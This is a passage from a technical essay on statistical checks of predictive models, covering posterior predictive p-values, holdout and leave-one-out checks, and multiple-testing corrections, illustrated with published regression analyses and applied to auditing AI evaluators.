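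Correlated labels cause another problem, because every formula so far concerns averages over single cases. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* also lists independent comparisons, with no annotator effects, among the assumptions that often fail. If one strict annotator judges a whole batch of answers, p(x) can be right on average while the real total varies far more than the simulated totals. A marginal check may then reject a model whose probabilities are correct. A test quantity can expose the correlation only if it involves several cases at once, such as how often two labels from the same annotator agree. Dwork and colleagues consider tests on m cases together, and show that a predictor passes these with a tolerance of ε if it passes single-case tests with a tolerance of ε/m. Their result requires fairly powerful single-case tests and assumes that the cases are independent, so it doesn't cover a shared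 annotator.

The table applies four checks to 500 long and 500 short answers. "Found" means that the expected real and simulated values differ.

| Misfit | People accept (long / short) | Model's p(x) (long / short) | Marginal check | Calibration by score | Average residual by length | Length given outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong base rate | 50% / 50% | 0.7 / 0.7 | Found: 500 real acceptances, 700 simulated | Found | Found | Missed |
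| Over-weighted feature | 50% / 50% | 0.7 / 0.3 | Missed | Found | Found | Found: 50% of real acceptances are long, 70% of simulated |
| Overconfidence unrelated to length | 50% / 50% | 0.9 or 0.1 at random | Missed | Found | Missed | Missed, but found with the score as the feature |
| No discrimination | 70% / 30% | 0.5 / 0.5 | Missed | Missed | Found | Found: 70% of real acceptances are long, 50% of simulated |
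| Correlated labels | 50% / 50%, in batches that rise and fall together | 0.5 / 0.5 | Missed on average, with false alarms | Missed on average, with false alarms | Missed on average, with false alarms | Missed on average, with false alarms if batches differ in length |

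## Whether the p-values can be trusted: proofs and simulation experiments

The comparisons in that table concern averages over very many cases. With a few hundred or a few thousand labels, an analyst must also judge whether a gap is larger than chance would produce, usually with the posterior predictive p-value. In a classical test, the p-value is uniform when the model is correct, meaning that it falls below 0.05 for 5% of data sets, below 0.2 for 20%, and so on. Posterior predictive p-values are generally not uniform but bunched around 0.5, so a threshold of 0.05 flags far fewer than 5% of correct models and also misses errors it would catch if the p-values were uniform.

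### Why checking on the fitting data pulls p-values towards 0.5

Suppose an analyst models n measurements as normal with an unknown mean μ and a known standard deviation σ. The prior for μ is normal with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, and the test quantity is the average of the measurements, ȳ. The posterior mean is ρȳ + (1 − ρ)μ₀, where ρ = σ₀²/(σ₀² + σ²/n) is close to 1 unless the data are few or the prior is strong. The simulated averages centre on this posterior mean with variance (1 + ρ)σ²/n, so the p-value is

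$$p_B = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{(1-\rho)(\bar y - \mu_0)}{\sqrt{(1+\rho)\,\sigma^2/n}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take 100 measurements with σ = σ₀ = 1 and μ₀ = 0. If the average is 3, which is three prior standard deviations from what the analyst expected, the p-value is 0.42. To bring it below 0.05, the average would have to be 23 prior standard deviations away. The check can hardly ever fail, because the analyst uses the average to position the simulations and then asks whether the average is near their centre.

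Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2024), in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*, show that the p-value for the average converges to 0.5 as the data grow, whatever the shape of the data. This happens even when they fit the normal model to data from a Cauchy distribution, whose extreme values are so frequent that averages never converge. The average is therefore a poor test quantity here, and the largest measurement would be a better one. The total number of 1s is similarly useless for checking a logistic regression with an intercept, because the score equations force the fitted total to equal the observed total.

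Most test quantities fall between these extremes. Let r be the correlation, across data sets, between T and the fitted model's prediction of T. In large samples from a correct model, the gap between the real T and its prediction has only 1 − r² times the variance of T, because the prediction accounts for the rest. The simulated values have 1 + r² times that variance, because they include the uncertainty about θ. The real value therefore tends to be closer to the centre of the simulated values than a typical simulation is. With r² = 0.5, the p-value falls below 0.05 for only 0.2% of data sets. If the analyst simulates from the single best estimate of θ, the simulated values vary less and the p-value falls below 0.05 for 1% of data sets.

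Robins, van der Vaart and Ventura proved the general result in 2000. When the mean of T depends on θ, both kinds of p-value are more concentrated around 0.5 than a uniform distribution, and the posterior predictive p-value is more concentrated than the other.

### Two early remedies and a misleading name

Rousseau (2009) presents an example from Bayarri and Berger in which the model is plainly wrong but the p-value can't be small. The model is normal with its mean fixed at 0 and an unknown σ, and T is the absolute value of the average. Suppose the data are four measurements, all very close to 1,000. The model fits them only if σ is about 1,000. The average then has a standard error of about 500, so 1,000 is only two standard errors from 0. With the usual uninformative prior for σ, the posterior predictive p-value never falls below 0.116, however closely the four measurements agree.

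In *P Values for Composite Null Models*, Bayarri and Berger (2000) proposed two alternatives. For the partial posterior predictive p-value, the analyst learns θ using the likelihood of the data given the observed T instead of the full likelihood, which removes the information in T. For the conditional predictive p-value, the analyst learns θ only from a second statistic, U, and simulates T given the observed U. In the example, U can be the spread of the measurements around their average. If that spread is tiny, σ must be tiny too, and an average of 1,000 is too far from 0 to fit the model. The conditional predictive p-value is then the same as that of an ordinary t-test. Robins and colleagues proved that both p-values are uniform in large samples.

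The word "conditional" in "conditional predictive p-value" refers to conditioning on a summary of the data, such as their spread, not on the outcome. An analyst could use the method for a marginal check or for an inputs-given-outcome check.

Neither method is in routine use. As Moran and colleagues point out, the partial version is often hard to compute, and the analyst must redo the calculation for every test quantity. It can also reduce to Box's prior predictive check when T contains all the information in the data about the parameters. The conditional version depends on finding a good U.

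### The dispute over uniformity

People disagree about whether the p-values need repair. In *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks*, Greenland, an epidemiologist, argues that a test should reject a correct model no more often than its stated rate and, within that limit, reject wrong models as often as possible. Posterior predictive p-values don't do this. He compares fitting and checking a model on the same data to testing a classifier on its own training data, which greatly overestimates the classifier's accuracy.

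Gelman replies that the p-value is a direct statement about replications and holds whether or not the p-values are uniform. He had made the same argument in a 2013 paper against the charge that these p-values use the data twice. In the exchange with Greenland, he adds that by the critics' reasoning, y² also uses the data twice. He takes it for granted that his models are false, so he wants to find out where they misfit and has no interest in rejecting 5% of true models.

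Their disagreement is clearest in an example where the prior for a quantity has mean 0 and standard deviation 100, and a measurement with a standard error of 1 comes out at 500. The posterior predictive p-value is 0.486. Greenland thinks that a result five prior standard deviations from expectation suggests a recording error, fraud or a badly mistaken prior, and that a method that overlooks it is dangerous. Gelman thinks the fitted model is fine for its purpose, because it will predict further measurements of the same quantity well and would fail only at predicting new quantities drawn from the prior. The same distinction applies to a reward model with a separate parameter for each annotator, which might predict new labels well for its existing annotators but badly for new ones. A check detects that failure only if the replications include new annotators.

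Greenland's position suits an auditor who must set an alarm threshold. If r² is 0.5, an alarm nominally set at 5% goes off for about one correct model in 450. The auditor doesn't know this unless someone has calculated r, so it is hard to interpret the absence of an alarm. Gelman's position suits a developer looking through plots for ways to improve a model, but one of his points also applies to the auditor. With a million labels, a test with a uniform p-value will reject a filter that predicts 50.0% spam when the true rate is 50.2%, because that gap is four standard deviations. An auditor therefore needs a minimum size of error worth acting on as well as a p-value threshold.

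### Recalibration and holdout checks

One repair is to recalibrate the posterior predictive p-value. Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk (2005), in *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values*, simulate many data sets from the prior and the model, compute the p-value for each, and see where the real p-value falls among them. This works in Greenland and Gelman's example, where 99.7% of the simulated data sets would have p-values between 0.491 and 0.509, so the real p-value of 0.486 is extreme. But the method requires fitting the model and simulating again for each simulated data set, and it cannot add information that the original p-value lacks. Moran and colleagues show that the p-value for the average ends up at 0.5, apart from simulation noise, for both normal and Cauchy data. The recalibrated p-value is then uniform in both cases, so it cannot detect a misfit.

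Their own method, the holdout predictive check, divides the data in two. The analyst fits the model to y^obs, simulates replicated data from it, and compares them with the held-out part:

$$p_{\text{HPC}} = \Pr\big(T(y^{\text{rep}}) \ge T(y^{\text{new}}) \mid y^{\text{obs}}, y^{\text{new}}\big).$$

The held-out T did not influence the fit, so if the two parts are equal in size, the variance of the gap between the held-out T and its prediction is 1 + r² times the variance of T. This is the same as in the simulations, so the p-value is uniform. Moran and colleagues prove this for test quantities that are approximately normal in large samples. *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling* (2026), which is about generators of inputs, relies on the same property. In the Cauchy example, the normal model predicts that the averages of the two parts will converge as the number of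 measurements grows, but they remain far apart, so the probability of rejecting the model approaches 1.

Moran and colleagues also ran experiments in which they knew the truth:

- **Regression.** They fitted 100 coefficients to 50 observations and varied the width of the prior. With a wide prior the model overfitted badly. The ordinary p-value stayed near 0.5 at every width and the recalibrated versions didn't reject the overfitted model either, while the holdout p-values moved close to 0. With a narrow prior, which prevented overfitting, the holdout p-values were approximately uniform over 100 repetitions.
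- **Factor analysis.** They generated 1,000 cases with six features from two hidden factors, using a square and a sine curve, and fitted a model that allows only straight-line relationships. The ordinary check rejected it in 12.6% of runs and the holdout check in 63.2%.
- **Topic models.** These models describe each document as a mixture of topics. On simulated documents from a correct model, the holdout p-values were approximately uniform and the ordinary ones were not. On *New York Times* articles, where the truth is unknown, the holdout check began to reject models with more than 200 topics, while the ordinary p-value stayed near 0.5 even with 1,000.

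The holdout check didn't reject topic models with very few topics. Moran and colleagues describe a similar result for models with too few clusters, which compensate with more varied simulations, so the real data look typical. Holding out data is a good way to detect overfitting, but a model that is too simple can still pass if the test quantity is a general measure of fit such as the likelihood.

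Li and Huggins (2022), in *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks*, independently developed nearly the same method. They also found that an earlier version of the holdout check was not calibrated, which led Moran and colleagues to correct it. Li and Huggins's single split check is identical to the corrected version. Their divided check uses p-values from several splits, so the result depends less on one arbitrary split. They tested both checks in simulations with standard and hierarchical models.

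Splitting leaves fewer labels for the check. In the earlier example of a model that gives long answers 0.56 and short ones 0.44 when people accept half of each, a check on 1,000 answers finds the error about three times in four, and a check on 500 finds it about half the time. An auditor of a finished evaluator can avoid this loss, because the developers have already fitted the model to other data and all of the auditor's labels are new. If p(x) is correct and the labels are independent, the real labels come from the same distribution as the simulated ones. The p-value is then uniform, except for small steps because counts are whole numbers, and needs no correction.

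### Checking each label against its own prediction

When labels are too scarce to set half of them aside, an analyst can use a leave-one-out check. For each case in turn, the check fits the model to all the other data and finds where the real outcome falls in the model's prediction for that case. For a continuous outcome, this position is the probability that the model assigns to values below the real one. If the model is right, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across cases.

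A binary label needs an extra step because the prediction is only a pair of probabilities. *Randomized Predictive P-values* (Feng, Sadeghpour and Li, 2019) explains the standard solution, which is to draw a random number u between 0 and 1 − p(x) if the label is 0, and between 1 − p(x) and 1 if the label is 1. With p(x) = 0.7, a label of 0 gives a number below 0.3 and a label of 1 gives a number above it. If 70% of such cases have label 1, the numbers are uniform. Without the randomization, they form clumps even when the model is correct.

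The average of u also has a simple connection to residuals. If the true probability of label 1 is q(x), the average of u for an input x is

$$E[u \mid x] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(q(x) - p(x)\big),$$

which is one half plus half the average residual. For the spam filter from the first section, the u-values are exactly uniform over all the mail, because the filter's scores are calibrated overall. But they average 0.40 for Portuguese messages and 0.525 for English ones. A test of overall uniformity would miss the filter's error, and a test of whether u depends on language would find it. The choice of feature matters as much here as in any other check.

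Leave-one-out values are not independent, because each label helps to fit the predictions for all the others. *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (Tesso and Vehtari, March 2026) proves that the correlation between any two values shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but that the combined effect can be large when the model has many effective parameters for the amount of data. The values are then more evenly spread than independent random numbers, and standard tests of uniformity rarely reject.

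They propose three tests that allow for the dependence. One sorts the values and compares each with the range expected for its position, for example the tenth smallest of 200. Another counts how many values fall below a series of points. The last looks at each value separately and asks whether it is too close to 0 or 1. Every test produces many p-values, which Tesso and Vehtari combine with a formula that tolerates correlation:

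$$p^{*} = 1 - F_{\text{Cauchy}}\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \tan\big((0.5 - p_j)\,\pi\big)\right).$$

The tangent turns a very small p-value into a very large number, which dominates the average. Combining 0.001 with three values of 0.5 gives about 0.004. Combining four values of 0.001 gives 0.001, so repeating the same evidence doesn't make it look stronger.

Refitting a model once per label is slow, so for Bayesian models analysts usually approximate the result by reweighting draws from the full posterior. Large neural networks have no such draws, and retraining them thousands of times is infeasible. For most AI evaluators, a holdout set is therefore the practical choice.

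### Uniform parametrization checks

*Bayesian model criticism using uniform parametrization checks* (Covington and Miller, 2025) describes a method that requires neither splitting the data nor refitting the model. Suppose we draw θ from the prior, simulate data using that θ, and then draw a new θ from the posterior given those data. Over many repetitions, the new values follow the prior distribution. If a posterior draw from real data looks very unlike a draw from the prior, something in the model is wrong.

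Covington and Miller rewrite the whole model, both parameters and data, as a function of independent uniform random numbers. Given the real data and one posterior draw, they work out which uniform numbers would have produced them. For a binary label, the uniform number is the random u just described, with p(x) computed from the drawn θ. If the model is correct, the numbers from a single draw are exactly independent and uniform at any sample size. The analyst can test whether one number is extreme, whether a group is uniform, and whether the numbers depend on each other or on an outside variable. A test based on a single draw is noisy, so they repeat it over many draws and combine the p-values with the same Cauchy formula.

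In one of their examples, the method finds correlated labels, which checks on single cases miss on average. They generated 100 labels in sequence. Each copied the previous one with probability 0.8 and was otherwise a coin flip. They then fitted a model that treats the labels as independent. The test for uniformity gave a p-value of 0.74, correctly indicating no problem with the overall rate, and the test for dependence between neighbours gave 0.000005. An auditor could run the same tests on labels sorted by annotator and time.

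They also simulated 100,000 time series of 500 points for each of five scenarios, using a model in which each value depends on the one before. When the model was correct, all the p-values were uniformly distributed. When the noise grew over time, only the test for dependence on time gave many small p-values. When each value also depended on the one two steps earlier, the test for that dependence gave the most small p-values, but all the others gave many too. A failed check therefore doesn't always identify the faulty part of the model.

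### False-alarm rates and power

Tesso and Vehtari compared these methods on data simulated from a correct model. The data had 50 groups and a smooth curve, which the model fitted with a spline. More spline terms make the model more complex, and more observations per group make the dependence weaker. Each figure is the share of 5,000 data sets in which a test rejected the correct model, and the target is 0.05. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) and Anderson–Darling (AD) tests are standard tests of uniformity.

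| Method | 48 terms, 10 per group | 6 terms, 10 per group | 12 terms, 5 per group | 12 terms, 15 per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, KS | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Leave-one-out, AD | 0.004 | 0.032 | 0.000 | 0.056 |
| Leave-one-out, sorted values | 0.006 | 0.039 | 0.004 | 0.068 |
| Leave-one-out, counts | 0.001 | 0.022 | 0.002 | 0.042 |
| Leave-one-out, extreme values | 0.048 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.052 |
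| One posterior draw | 0.056 | 0.052 | 0.048 | 0.044 |
| Uniform parametrization, KS | 0.066 | 0.083 | 0.063 | 0.088 |
| Uniform parametrization, AD | 0.092 | 0.093 | 0.090 | 0.107 |

Only the extreme-value test and the single posterior draw keep their false-alarm rates close to the target throughout. The sorted-value test rejects too rarely when the model is complex, and slightly too often in the last column. The uniform parametrization checks reject up to twice as often as they should. Covington and Miller report that the false-alarm rate of their combined p-value is close to the target for thresholds up to 0.05, but their large simulation used one draw per data set, so it didn't test the combination. The single-draw figures in the table suggest that the excess comes from combining draws. If an auditor uses the combined version at a nominal 5%, the actual false-alarm rate may be 10%.

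To measure power, Tesso and Vehtari simulated data that departed from the fitted model by increasing amounts. When the data had more extreme values than a normal model predicts, the extreme-value test was clearly the best. When the data had fewer, every method did poorly, and the power of the new tests fell to zero. When counts varied more than a binomial or Poisson model predicts, the new tests generally did better than uniform parametrization checks, though the extreme-value test had no advantage in the binomial case. In simulations based on a cannabis treatment trial with 128 participants, where most of the uncertainty came from noise in the outcomes, uniform parametrization checks did better than the extreme-value test and slightly worse than the sorted-value test. Tesso and Vehtari recommend starting with a single posterior draw, because it takes little computation, and using the sorted-value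 test as the default for leave-one-out values.

For a classifier, the extreme-value test would mainly detect confident mistakes, because a value of u very close to 0 is likely only if the label is 0 and p(x) is close to 1. It would be poor at detecting a model that predicts a 0.7 probability of acceptance for long answers and 0.3 for short ones when people accept half of each.

Measuring a false-alarm rate or power directly requires knowing whether the model is right, which is only possible in simulations like these. The simulations can't show which errors are common in real evaluators. They mostly cover small statistical models, such as regressions, time series and models with 50 groups. The largest are the topic models, and none is a neural classifier, a reward model or an LLM judge. The argument for a fixed evaluator and new, independent labels still applies to these larger systems because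 it doesn't depend on the size of the model. The results for leave-one-out and uniform parametrization checks depend on having a posterior, so there is little reason to assume that they hold for a network with only a rough approximation to one.

### The cost of testing many features

If p-values are uniform and an auditor checks 20 independent features of a perfect evaluator at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With 100 features, it is over 99%.

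The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 100 features the threshold becomes 0.0005, and a gap must exceed about 3.5 standard deviations instead of 2. The check on 1,000 answers that found the 0.56/0.44 error three times in four now finds it about once in five. The auditor would need about 2,400 answers to restore the original power with 100 features, and about 3,900 with 10,000 features. Because this number grows slowly, it can make sense to test a large class of features, as multiaccuracy does, if the auditor can afford the labels.

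Bonferroni's correction is stricter than necessary when features overlap, as length in words and length in sentences do. An auditor can avoid this by using simulated labels to set the threshold. For each replicated data set, the auditor computes the gap for every feature, divides it by its standard deviation, and records the largest result. The real data fail the check if their largest gap, scaled the same way, exceeds 95% of these maxima. Overlapping features tend to produce large gaps together, so they raise the threshold less than unrelated ones would. An auditor who can tolerate some false leads can instead limit the expected share of false alarms among the features flagged. Covington and Miller recommend the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for independent tests and the more cautious Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure for dependent ones. Tests of different features on the same labels are usually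 dependent.

Repeatedly checking and improving a model raises the same issue. Covington and Miller illustrate a solution called alpha spending with a logistic regression for 8,730 survey answers about smoking from 1,760 adolescents. Before starting, they allowed a total false-alarm rate of 0.2, split equally between two rounds of checks. In the first round, they ran five tests on a model with no input variables. After correction, the tests showed that the model needed survey wave and parental smoking as inputs, but not sex. In the second round, they found no evidence that the effect of parental smoking changed over time, but a test of the differences between individuals gave a p-value of 0.0000003. They then modelled those differences with two bell curves instead of one, and one of the resulting groups consisted almost entirely of people who never smoked regularly.

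No correction works if the analyst chooses the feature after seeing the same labels. Covington and Miller make this criticism of a textbook check on 66 measurements of the speed of light, two of which are far too low. The check uses the smallest measurement as its test quantity, apparently chosen after someone looked at the data. This problem is especially likely with inputs-given-outcome checks, because they let the analyst look at the cases before choosing a feature. Someone who reads 200 spam messages, notices that few are in Portuguese, and then computes a p-value for Portuguese on those 200 messages has in effect tested every feature they might have noticed. The p-value is reliable only if it is computed from labels the analyst had not seen when choosing the feature.

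## Data analyses with regression models: marginal and conditional checks side by side

Several published analyses ran both a marginal check and a conditional check on the same fitted model. Their data sets are small by machine learning standards, at about 260 flats, 30 dogs and 4,654 households. The analysts knew their subject and tried a handful of features, but because the data were real, they couldn't learn the true probabilities. Most chose their example to demonstrate a plot. We therefore can't use these results to estimate how often a marginal check misses an error that a conditional check would find, but they do show what such a miss looks like in real data.

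### Cockroaches in flats

In an example from Säilynoja and colleagues, the models predict whether a city flat will have any cockroaches after a trial of pest control. About 160 flats had some and about 100 had none. The simplest model has only an intercept, so it gives every flat the same probability, about 0.62. The next is a negative binomial regression, which predicts the number of roaches from inputs such as the count at the start of the study. Its probability of at least one roach is

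$$p(x) = 1 - \left(\frac{\varphi}{\varphi + \mu(x)}\right)^{\varphi},$$

where μ(x) is the expected count and φ is a single number, shared by all flats, that controls how widely counts vary. A zero-inflated version adds a second regression for the probability that a flat has no roaches whatever its expected count.

The intercept-only and negative binomial models both pass the marginal check, a bar graph of flats with and without roaches. The intercept-only model predicts the two totals exactly. The negative binomial model is slightly off, but its 95% intervals contain the real totals. Someone relying on this graph alone would slightly prefer the intercept-only model, even though it uses no inputs.

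A calibration plot distinguishes the two models. For the intercept-only model, it has a single point on the diagonal. That model is calibrated but useless for deciding which flats to inspect, so passing a calibration check is not evidence that a model can tell cases apart. The negative binomial model does tell flats apart, but about 90% of its predictions are between 0.5 and 0.9, and roaches were clearly rarer than predicted in the flats with the lowest scores, so it is under-confident about flats with no roaches.

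The formula suggests that this happens because a model with one φ for both heavy infestations and empty flats cannot easily produce low probabilities. If φ is 0.3, for example, an expected count of 100 gives a probability of 0.83, and an expected count of 3 still gives 0.51. The zero-inflated model does not have this constraint. Its predictions are spread over most of the range, and its calibration curve stays inside the band.

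### How the curve and its band are built

These curves come from the pool adjacent violators algorithm, which merges neighbouring cases wherever the labels fall as the score rises. For example, suppose six flats have scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 and labels 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. The 1 at 0.4 comes before a 0 at 0.5, so the algorithm replaces both with their average, 0.5. That is still above the 0 at 0.6, so it replaces all three labels with their average, 1/3. The sequence is now 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1, 1, which never falls, so the algorithm stops. Among all sequences that never fall, this one gives the labels the highest likelihood. Plotting it against the scores gives the staircase, which estimates how often the label is 1 at each score.

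The band comes from simulated labels:

1. For each flat, draw a label that is 1 with probability p(x).
2. Run the algorithm on the simulated labels to get a new staircase.
3. Repeat about 1,000 times and, at each score, mark the range that contains the middle 95% of the staircases.

This is a posterior predictive check with the whole staircase as the test quantity. For flexible models, Säilynoja and colleagues recommend leave-one-out predictions so that no label influences its own score.

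The band covers 95% of simulations at each score separately, so even a calibrated model's staircase can easily leave it at some score. The negative binomial curve leaves it only briefly, near a score of 0.6, which by itself is weak evidence of miscalibration. The algorithm also assumes that roaches become more common as the score rises. If a model ranked the flats exactly backwards, the algorithm would merge all the labels into one horizontal line at 0.62, much as it would for scores assigned at random.

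### Residuals against an input

To find where a model errs, an analyst can sort the flats by an input, divide them into groups and average the residuals in each group. If the model is right, the average in a group of m flats has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of

$$\frac{1}{m}\sqrt{\sum_i p(x_i)\,(1-p(x_i))}.$$

Gelman, Goegebeur and colleagues (2000) found in *Diagnostic checks for discrete data regression models using posterior predictive simulations* that these binned residual plots are especially easy to use, because the reference distribution is so simple that analysts can often judge the plots without simulations. But the plots aren't very sensitive in small data sets. With 260 flats in nine equal groups and probabilities near 0.6, the standard deviation of each group's average residual is 0.09, so a group's average error has to reach about 18 percentage points to stand out.

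For the negative binomial model, the plot against the starting count shows two errors. Flats that began with almost no roaches had roaches afterwards less often than the model predicted, and flats that began with around 70 had them more often. (Säilynoja and colleagues also describe the errors at low to medium starting counts as overestimates, but the positive residuals there mean they are underestimates.) The zero-inflated model largely removes the first error, but the residuals for starting counts around 70 are still well outside their interval.

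Säilynoja and colleagues also offer a version without bins, in which the staircase value replaces the label in each residual. The staircase value depends only on the score, so two flats with the same score always have the same adjusted residual, whatever their starting counts. For the spam filter in the first section, the staircase would match the scores of 0.6 and 0.2 exactly, so every adjusted residual would be zero. A plot of them against language would show no errors, even though the ordinary residuals average −0.2 for Portuguese. The adjusted plot can show which inputs go with miscalibrated scores, but it can't show errors that cancel among cases with the same score. This may be why the adjusted plot for the zero-inflated model flags only one flat while the binned plot still shows a large error around 70. An auditor looking for errors on particular inputs should therefore keep the binned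 plot.

Binned residuals can also raise false alarms if the model shrinks its estimates. Suppose a model has a parameter for each apartment block and pulls every block's estimate towards the overall average. It might predict 0.8 for a block where 90% of flats had roaches and 0.4 for one where 30% did. The residuals are then positive where predictions are high and negative where they are low, so a plot of residuals against predictions slopes upwards even if the model is right. In *Open problem: how to make residual plots for multilevel models* (2023), Gelman attributes the slope to this shrinkage and says it should disappear if the analyst plots residuals against simulated parameter values. Using new labels also avoids the problem.

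### Three or more verdicts

Bar graphs are no better when there are more categories. In another example from Säilynoja and colleagues, a model assigns cases to classes A, B and C, and the observed share of each class is very close to the predicted share. They then draw a calibration plot for each class against the other two. The plot for A looks fine, but B and C are more common than predicted at low scores and less common at high ones, because the model confuses the two and is overconfident about both.

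Confusion of this kind can cancel completely in the totals. Suppose a model gives B a probability of 0.8 and C 0.2 in 100 cases, and the reverse in another 100, when the true probability of B is 0.6 in the first group and 0.4 in the second. The model predicts 100 cases of B in total, which is also the expected number. But B makes up only 60% of the cases where the model gave it 0.8, and 40% of those where the model gave it 0.2.

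For ordered grades, such as marks from 1 to 5, Säilynoja and colleagues check the probabilities that a grade is at most 1, 2, 3 and 4, with one calibration plot for each. They compare two models, one of which contains a coding error. The models' bar graphs look almost the same, with the count for grade 2 barely outside the faulty model's interval and barely inside the other's. In the calibration plots, the faulty model's curves are S-shaped, a sign of under-confidence, while the other model's curves stay inside the band almost everywhere.

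### Dogs learning to avoid a shock

In the 1950s Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller analysed an experiment in which 30 dogs each had 25 trials. In each trial a light came on, and a dog that did not jump out of its cage within a few seconds received an electric shock. Bush and Mosteller fitted a model of learning, simulated 30 "stat-dogs" from it and compared them with the real ones. Gelman (2016), in *The real dogs and the stat-dogs*, counts this among the earliest uses of simulation to check a statistical model.

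A logistic regression on each dog's earlier shocks and avoidances passes two checks that ignore the order of the trials. The mean and standard deviation of the number of shocks per dog in 1,000 replicated data sets are both close to the real values. Grouping the labels by trial reveals a misfit in the early trials. The cause is easiest to see in a simpler logistic model from *Stochastic learning in dogs* (Gelman, 2022), which uses only the trial number and gives a 0.88 probability of shock on the first trial. At that probability, three or four of the 30 dogs would be expected to avoid the first shock, and the chance that none would is about 2%. All 30 real dogs received it, because the experimenters had excluded any dog that jumped before the first trial.

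Bush and Mosteller's own model doesn't have this problem:

$$\Pr(\text{shock}) = a^{\text{earlier shocks}} \times b^{\text{earlier avoidances}}.$$

The probability is 1 before any trials, as it should be. Gelman's estimates are 0.92 for a and 0.78 for b, so each earlier shock lowers the probability by 8% and each earlier avoidance by 22%. This model shows no visible misfit to the number of avoidances over time.

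Gelman, Goegebeur and colleagues used data on behavioural learning to compare test quantities. Three kinds worked well: displays of the entire data set, plots of binned or smoothed residuals against inputs, and quantities designed around a specific concern. One display of the entire data set is a grid with one row per dog, sorted by the trial of each dog's last shock, next to the same grid for simulated dogs.

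Plots of latent residuals did not work well. They assume that a hidden continuous variable determines each label, with a shock whenever the variable is above zero, and they use simulated values of that variable. For a logistic regression, each residual is the random number u from the leave-one-out checks, on a different scale. One of the methods that failed, a quantile–quantile plot, compares the overall distribution of these residuals with the one the model assumes. It therefore checks whether u is uniform overall, and the spam filter would pass that check.

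Conditional checks can also fail to distinguish between two models. In *Posterior predictive checking*, Vehtari and Gelman (2024) dropped the first trial, whose outcome was certain, and gave each dog its own parameters in both the logistic model and the Bush–Mosteller model. Calibration plots from leave-one-out predictions looked good for both models, as did residuals against time. The logistic model predicted left-out labels better by 3.8 units of log-probability (standard error 3.1). When the models predicted each trial from earlier trials only, the Bush–Mosteller model did better by 2.3 (standard error 3.5). Vehtari and Gelman conclude that the data can't separate the two.

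The models do differ in what they imply about learning, and a model's parameters can be misleading even when the model passes its checks. In the Bush–Mosteller model, b is smaller than a, but this doesn't show that dogs learn more from avoiding a shock than from receiving one. Vehtari and Gelman tested this by simulating dogs from a logistic regression in which the probability of shock depends only on the trial number, so the simulated dogs didn't learn from either event. When they fitted the Bush–Mosteller model to these dogs, the estimates of a and b were again clearly different.

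### Cancer recurrence

*Predictive Assessment and Comparison of Bayesian Survival Models for Cancer Recurrence* uses simulated patients because its two authors were not allowed to publish results from the real ones, who had surgery for a tumour of the digestive tract. The authors fitted a yearly model to the real data and generated the simulated patients from it. In this model, the probability of recurrence stays low during three years of drug treatment, jumps when treatment ends and then declines.

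They then fitted several models to the artificial patients. One was an exponential model, which assumes each patient's risk is constant over time. It is wrong here because it can't represent a treatment that wears off, but it still passed the overall check. That check compares the share of patients still without a recurrence at the end of each year with the same share in replicated data. The observed share was within the range of the replicated data in all ten years. A Weibull model, whose fitted risk rises steadily over time, failed the same check, so the check can detect some errors in timing.

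The yearly model passed its calibration plot, including an enlarged view of the probabilities below about 0.25, where most of them lie. This is little evidence for the model, because a model of the same form generated the data. The exponential model's pass is more informative, because it shows that a model with a known and medically important error can pass a marginal check. The paper recommends drawing a separate calibration plot for each time interval, though the case study does not do this for the exponential model. If an analyst drew these plots for treated patients alone, the exponential model's constant risk should be too high during treatment and too low just after it.

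### Choosing a car

Brathwaite ran the fullest comparison. Each of 4,654 households had picked one of six hypothetical vehicles in a survey, and an earlier study had modelled their choices with a multinomial logit. With two vehicles instead of six, the logit would be a Bradley–Terry model whose rewards are weighted sums of features. Brathwaite applied seven checks to the model, used the results to revise it, and repeated the checks.

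| Check | What it compares | Original model | Revised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood of all the choices | One overall number | No misfit | – |
| Number choosing each fuel | Outcomes alone | No misfit | – |
| Calibration for methanol vehicles | Outcome given score | Unreliable | Better, still unreliable |
| Share choosing sport utility vehicles, by price | Outcome given input | 7 of 10 points outside the expected range | 2 of 10 outside |
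| Regular cars chosen that cost 2 cents a mile to run | Inputs given outcome | 835, more than in 96% of simulations | More than in 86% |
| Prices of the electric cars chosen | Inputs given outcome | Real curve leaves the simulated band | Stays inside |
| Prices of the sport utility vehicles chosen | Inputs given outcome | At or beyond the edge of the band for most prices | In the middle |

Price here means price relative to the logarithm of household income. Brathwaite adapted the inputs-given-outcome checks from a 1984 suggestion by Rubin, who preferred to judge an estimate of Pr(y = 1 | x) by what it implies about the inputs of cases with a given outcome.

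The two aggregate checks had almost no chance of failing. The model has a separate constant for each fuel other than petrol, so the score equations force the predicted number of vehicles with each fuel to match the real number. The log-likelihood of a fitted logit on its own data is similarly uninformative. Operating cost has only one coefficient, so fitting the model forces the predicted average cost of the chosen vehicles to match the real average, but does not force a match on the number of regular cars chosen at exactly 2 cents a mile.

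Some of the conditional failures are weaker evidence of misfit than they look. Brathwaite's procedure checks every input for every vehicle type, so some count is bound to exceed 96% of simulations even if the model is right. The price curves are more convincing because three different plots show a misfit.

In response, Brathwaite let the effect of price differ above and below a relative price of 3, and let the effects of most features differ by fuel and body type. The model grew from 21 coefficients to 89. Because Brathwaite chose these changes using the same data, the better plots in the last column don't independently confirm them. In tenfold cross-validation, which offers a partial test, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to households' actual choices rose only from 20.3% to 20.4%. Guessing among six vehicles would give 16.7%.

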